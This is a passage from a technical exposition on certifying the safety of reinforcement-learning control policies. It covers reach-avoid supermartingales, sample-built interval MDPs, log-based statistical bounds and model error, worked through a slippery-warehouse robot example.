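A designer with a model good enough for a shield can also train the policy entirely in that model, prove a bound on the trained policy's failure probability, and only then run it on a real robot. The other kind of offline learning uses a fixed record of past runs instead of a simulator. Neither method causes new falls during learning. The safety claim then depends entirely on the *certificate*, a proof or statistical bound that must hold for a real system on which the learned policy has never run.

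### A function that has to fall on average

With a finite table of states and known probabilities, solving the recursion for S(π) is certificate enough. A continuous system has too many states for that. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, therefore train a second neural network beside the policy. Its output Z(x) is a kind of danger level for state x. They call Z a *reach-avoid supermartingale* if it meets four conditions, given here with p as the permitted probability of failure (in the paper, p is the required probability of success):

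- Z is never negative.
- Z is at most 1 in every starting state.
- Z is at least 1/p in every unsafe state.
- From every state outside the target where Z is below 1/p, the average value of Z one step later is lower by at least some fixed ε > 0:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Z(X_{t+1})\mid X_t=x]\le Z(x)-\varepsilon .$$

At p = 0.01, Z has to climb from 1 or less to 100 or more before a run can fail, and on average Z moves down. If we follow each run until it reaches either the target or a state with Z ≥ 1/p, and f is the probability that it ends in a state with Z ≥ 1/p, then the average of Z at that moment is at least f/p, because Z is never negative. This average is also at most 1, because it started at 1 or less and never rose, so f ≤ p.

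The risk budget in the previous section relies on the same argument, and pZ, capped at 1, is a Lyapunov function in the sense of Chow and colleagues. The new element is ε. Because Z starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below zero, a run lasts at most 1/ε steps on average and is therefore certain to stop. The certificate thus also guarantees arrival with probability at least 1−p, so a robot that never leaves its starting square cannot have one, even though it is p-safe.

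In the five-state example, the coin-tossing policy fails with probability 0.42. These values certify it for p = 0.5:

| State | Z | Average Z one step later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.925 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 4 (unsafe) | 2 | |
| 5 (target) | 0 | |

The smallest drop is 0.06, so the certificate also shows that a run takes at most about 17 moves on average. The true average is 2.05.

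### Checking infinitely many states

Training encourages the network to meet the four conditions but doesn't guarantee that it will, so a separate program has to verify them. Žikelić and colleagues first train the policy with PPO, using a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in unsafe states. The learner then adjusts both networks to reduce violations of the conditions at a list of sample states. The verifier checks the whole state space, adds to the list any state where a condition may fail, and refines its grid for the next round. The loop ends when the check succeeds. If it hasn't succeeded after three hours, the loop stops and the result is "unknown".

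For the limits on starting and unsafe states, the verifier feeds whole grid cells through the network as intervals and gets bounds on Z in each cell. The average drop is harder to check. It requires *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how fast a function can change: if the input moves by Δ, the output moves by at most L times Δ. Suppose every state is within Δ of a grid point. Moving from the grid point to the state changes the action by at most L_πΔ, the next state by at most L_f(1+L_π)Δ, and Z at the next state by at most L_Z times that. Z at the present state changes by at most L_ZΔ. If the average drop at every grid point exceeds

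$$L_Z\big(1+L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)\,\Delta,$$

then Z also falls on average everywhere in between.

If all three constants are 2, the factor in front of Δ is 14. For a drop of 0.01, Δ has to be about 0.0007, and a square with sides of length 3 then needs about 18 million grid points. With four state variables instead of two, the grid would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ points. Kariotoglou and colleagues describe the same exponential growth for older grid methods, which compute success probabilities directly. Žikelić and colleagues penalise large Lipschitz constants during training so that they can use a coarser grid, but their three test tasks all have only two state variables.

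| Task | Highest success probability verified | Failure probability not ruled out | Success probability with an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system with limited control | 93.3% | 6.7% | 83.4% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 7.9% | 47.9% |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | 9.6% | none |

The earlier method proves arrival first and then works out a safety bound, which evidently makes the bound much looser than necessary. Even the better bounds are far from p = 0.01, although the policies may be much safer than the bounds guarantee.

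In a second experiment, Žikelić and colleagues cut the initial training from 100 rounds to 20. With the policy held fixed, the search for a certificate timed out on all three tasks. When the loop could also change the policy, it verified 96.7 per cent for the linear system and 80.9 per cent for collision avoidance, but still nothing for the pendulum. The linear system got a better figure from the worse starting policy. These figures depend on the course of the search as well as on the policy, and a failed search is not evidence that a policy is dangerous.

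More recent work seeks certificates that are easier to find. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce one as a by-product. If the learner earns a reward of 1 for every step in the target, its expected discounted reward rises on average as it approaches the target. The difference between the largest possible discounted reward and this value therefore falls on average, and serves as the certificate. The designer then only has to evaluate the policy and check the certificate's conditions. But the theorem covers only policies that meet the requirement with probability 1, so it cannot be used on a floor where every route is slippery. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) allows some risk and a certificate that can change from step to step, for systems with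 polynomial dynamics.

### Interval models built from samples

The method of Žikelić and colleagues requires a formula for the dynamics and the noise distribution. An *interval Markov decision process* can be built without either. The designer divides the continuous state space into cells, treats each cell as one state, and gives each transition a lower and an upper bound on its probability instead of a single value. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) shows how to learn such a model from noisy observations. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software tool that requires only a simulator it can reset and a Lipschitz bound on the dynamics.

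For each cell and command, DARSY simulates M moves from points in the cell. Each sample shows where one point went. The Lipschitz bound limits how far from there any other point of the cell could have landed under the same noise, so the sample becomes a small ball. A ball that lies entirely inside cell y counts as a certain arrival in y, and a ball that only touches y as a possible one. The Clopper–Pearson formula, an exact binomial bound, turns the certain arrivals into a lower bound on the probability and the possible ones into an upper bound. If no ball touches y, the upper bound is

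$$1-\Big(\frac{\delta'}{2}\Big)^{1/M},$$

where δ′ is the permitted error for one interval. Dividing the overall δ by the number of intervals gives a δ′ at which all of them hold together with probability at least 1−δ.

DARSY then finds the policy with the highest probability of success under the worst probabilities within the intervals, unlike pSRL, which uses optimistic estimates to encourage exploration. In a simulator, exploration uses only computing time.

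Certifying a policy before use can take a very large number of samples. The pendulum benchmark has 200 × 200 cells and three commands, or 120,000 pairs of cell and command. If each pair needs ten confidence intervals and the total failure probability is δ = 0.01, then with M samples per pair, the upper bound on the probability of a transition that never occurs in the data is about 19/M. Getting that bound below 0.0005 requires about 39,000 samples per pair, or 4.6 billion in all. A simulator could conceivably generate that many samples, but a robot could not.

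The bounds for cells that no sample reached also add up. With 40,000 cells at 0.0005 each, they total 20, so the worst case could assign all the probability left over from the lower bounds to the most dangerous cells. DARSY therefore uses a small first batch of samples to draw a box around the plausible next states. It uses a second, independent batch to compute probability intervals for the cells inside the box and a single bound on the probability of leaving it, which counts as failure. DARSY can also bound the probability of entering a block of neighbouring cells, since a ball on the border between two cells may still lie inside the block. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) proves that bounds on these blocks give a higher guaranteed success probability for the same cells.

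The Lipschitz step makes the analysis more conservative. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that it can enlarge the balls enough to include transitions that never occurred in the data. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) uses the step differently, for systems where the noise is added to the next state. An action in its model means "steer towards this cell", so the policy can use a different command at each point of a cell.

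*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) uses the interval model only to design a policy, then certifies the finished policy directly from data. This avoids the caution because the intervals don't have to contain the true probabilities.

### What a record without failures proves

Certifying one finished policy can take surprisingly little data. Suppose the warehouse has logs of n crossings, all under the same policy and none with a fall. If the policy's risk were above 1 per cent, the probability of such a record would be below 0.99ⁿ. This is at most 5 per cent once

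$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1,$$

so 299 clean crossings support a claim of at most 1 per cent risk at 95 per cent confidence. DARSY's formula guards against errors in both directions and would require 368. If the logs contain one fall, the claim needs 473 crossings, and with two falls it needs 628. A good policy can easily miss the strictest version of the test: at a true risk of 0.5 per cent, it completes 299 crossings without a fall only 22 per cent of the time.

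The designer has to settle on the policy before looking at the logs that certify it. Someone who tests twenty candidates and keeps any that passes has twenty chances of accepting an unsafe policy by luck, and needs 597 clean crossings per candidate to restore 95 per cent confidence. The logs also have to be complete, because if a fall destroys the recorder, the surviving logs will show only clean crossings even when the policy is unsafe.

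### Actions that are missing from the record

Those 299 crossings certify the policy that made them, but learning is meant to find a different one. Using the old policy's logs to certify the new policy raises the problem of *coverage*, because only logs that match the new policy at every move are usable. If the old policy chooses the new policy's command with probability 0.9 at each of 20 moves, about 12 per cent of the logs match, and the designer needs about 2,500 logs to get 299 usable ones. If the old policy chose among four commands at random, the designer would need about 3 × 10¹⁴ logs. No number of logs is enough if the new policy requires a command that the old policy never gave.

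A learner can handle gaps in the data by assuming the worst. Badings and colleagues note that their technique also works on a fixed data set, and their formula gives the interval from 0 to 1 for any cell and command without samples. The resulting guarantee is proven to hold with confidence 1−δ, however patchy the data, provided the Lipschitz bound is correct and the noise in the samples is independent.

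If a long record of the five-state example contains only action 2, the learner has to treat action 1 as certain to fail. At p = 0.5, it can still take action 1 in state 3 in half of all episodes, which uses up its allowance and lowers the expected cost from −0.202 to −0.352. As in the gamble with the unknown door, the learner has only limited how often it takes the action, without certifying it.

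Most offline methods rely on learned estimates instead. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) gives the usual formulation: maximise the expected reward subject to a limit on the expected discounted cost and a second limit on how far the new policy π may depart from the policy π_β behind the record,

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\le\epsilon .$$

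The second limit keeps the learner near actions it has data on. A strict enough limit would be enough to prove the new policy safe. If the new policy departs from the old one with probability at most e in each state, its failure probability over T moves can be higher by at most Te. But if the old policy's record shows a risk of at most 0.005, the allowed risk is p = 0.01, and there are 20 moves, then e can be at most 0.00025, so the new policy would be almost identical to the old one. With a looser limit, safety depends on the estimated cost, which is least reliable where the two policies differ.

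*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other stages at which a safety estimate can be used. Some methods use it to screen actions while they improve the policy, and one uses a learned barrier function to filter actions later. The paper's own method trains a policy separately and checks each proposed action at deployment against learned estimates of *viability*, roughly whether the system can still stay safe afterwards. This is a shield with a learned model. Tests can show that such a filter works on the tasks tested. Bounding the real failure probability would also require a bound on the error of the estimates, and the recorded data cannot provide that for actions they do not contain unless the designer adds an assumption such as DARSY's Lipschitz bound.

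### Who bore the risk

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* describes the standard offline data set as coming from an unknown policy and containing both safe and unsafe runs. If the data comes from a real system, the unsafe runs involved real people, such as those on the stairs, other drivers or patients, and may not have been subject to any limit p. Estimating the 3 per cent risk of the short route to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 crossings and 34 falls, whether the data is collected online or offline. An online learner has to count those falls against its allowance, while an offline learner starts its count at zero because the falls are already in the data. Using old accident records is obviously better than repeating the accidents, but collecting new data with a reckless policy and then reporting "no violations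 during training" would just leave the violations out of the count.

A simulator avoids most of this, at the price of possibly being wrong.

### When the real system differs from the model

The drop ε in a supermartingale allows for some model error. Z can be capped at 1/p without affecting the proof. If the model then misplaces a share e of the probability at one step, the average of Z after that step changes by at most e/p, so the certificate still holds for any e below εp. In the five-state example, that limit is 0.03. But on a route of 20 moves, ε cannot exceed 1/20, so at p = 0.01 the model must misplace less than 0.0005 of the probability per move. Few people can model a warehouse floor that accurately. The shields in the previous section were just as sensitive to model error.

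Larger errors are tolerable if they are confined to a known place. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, consider a robot in a warehouse with nine rooms and slippery floors. A certificate guarantees that it gets from room 4 to room 5 with probability at least 0.88. Then something changes in room 2, and nobody knows what. Let z be the lowest value of Z in that room. A run starts at 1 or less, so it reaches the room with probability at most 1/z. Counting every such visit as a failure gives a new bound on the failure probability,

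$$p'=\max\{p,\ 1/z\}\qquad\text{for } z\ge1,$$

which holds whatever has happened there. In the example the guarantee falls from 0.88 to 0.70, so z is about 3.3.

If z is below 1, no guarantee is left, which can be too pessimistic. In the five-state example, Z is 0.95 in state 2, so any change to state 2 voids the certificate. But the coin-tossing policy visits state 2 in only half its runs, so even if all of those runs now failed, its failure probability would be 0.7.

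The robot's usual route from room 0 to room 8 runs through room 2, and its guarantee drops to zero. A detour over four other legs still has a guarantee of 0.88 × 0.84 × 0.75 × 0.62, or about 0.34. Lutz and colleagues repeated this for seven rooms, and the average guarantee for the whole trip was 0.38. Computing new certificates from scratch gave 0.20 and took about a thousand times as long. Reusing the existing certificates is therefore well worth doing, but a guarantee of 0.38 still allows failure in more than half of all trips.

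The method also requires the operator to know where the change is. If the whole floor is a little more slippery than the simulated one, the operator cannot tell from the certificate. An offline policy does not change after deployment, so one with a certified risk of 1 per cent and a true risk of 3 per cent will cause about 600 falls over 20,000 crossings instead of 200. pSRL estimates its probabilities on the real floor, so it avoids this problem as long as the floor stays the same.

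An operator can at least count falls and set an alarm for the seventh in 300 crossings. A policy with a true risk of 1 per cent per crossing would set it off about 3 per cent of the time, and one with a 3 per cent risk about 80 per cent of the time. The worse policy causes nine falls on average over 300 crossings, so the operator finds out that the model was wrong only after accidents have happened.

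Correcting the policy requires further learning, with the certified policy as the baseline. The baseline's certified risk must then be well below p so that the learner can explore without exceeding p.
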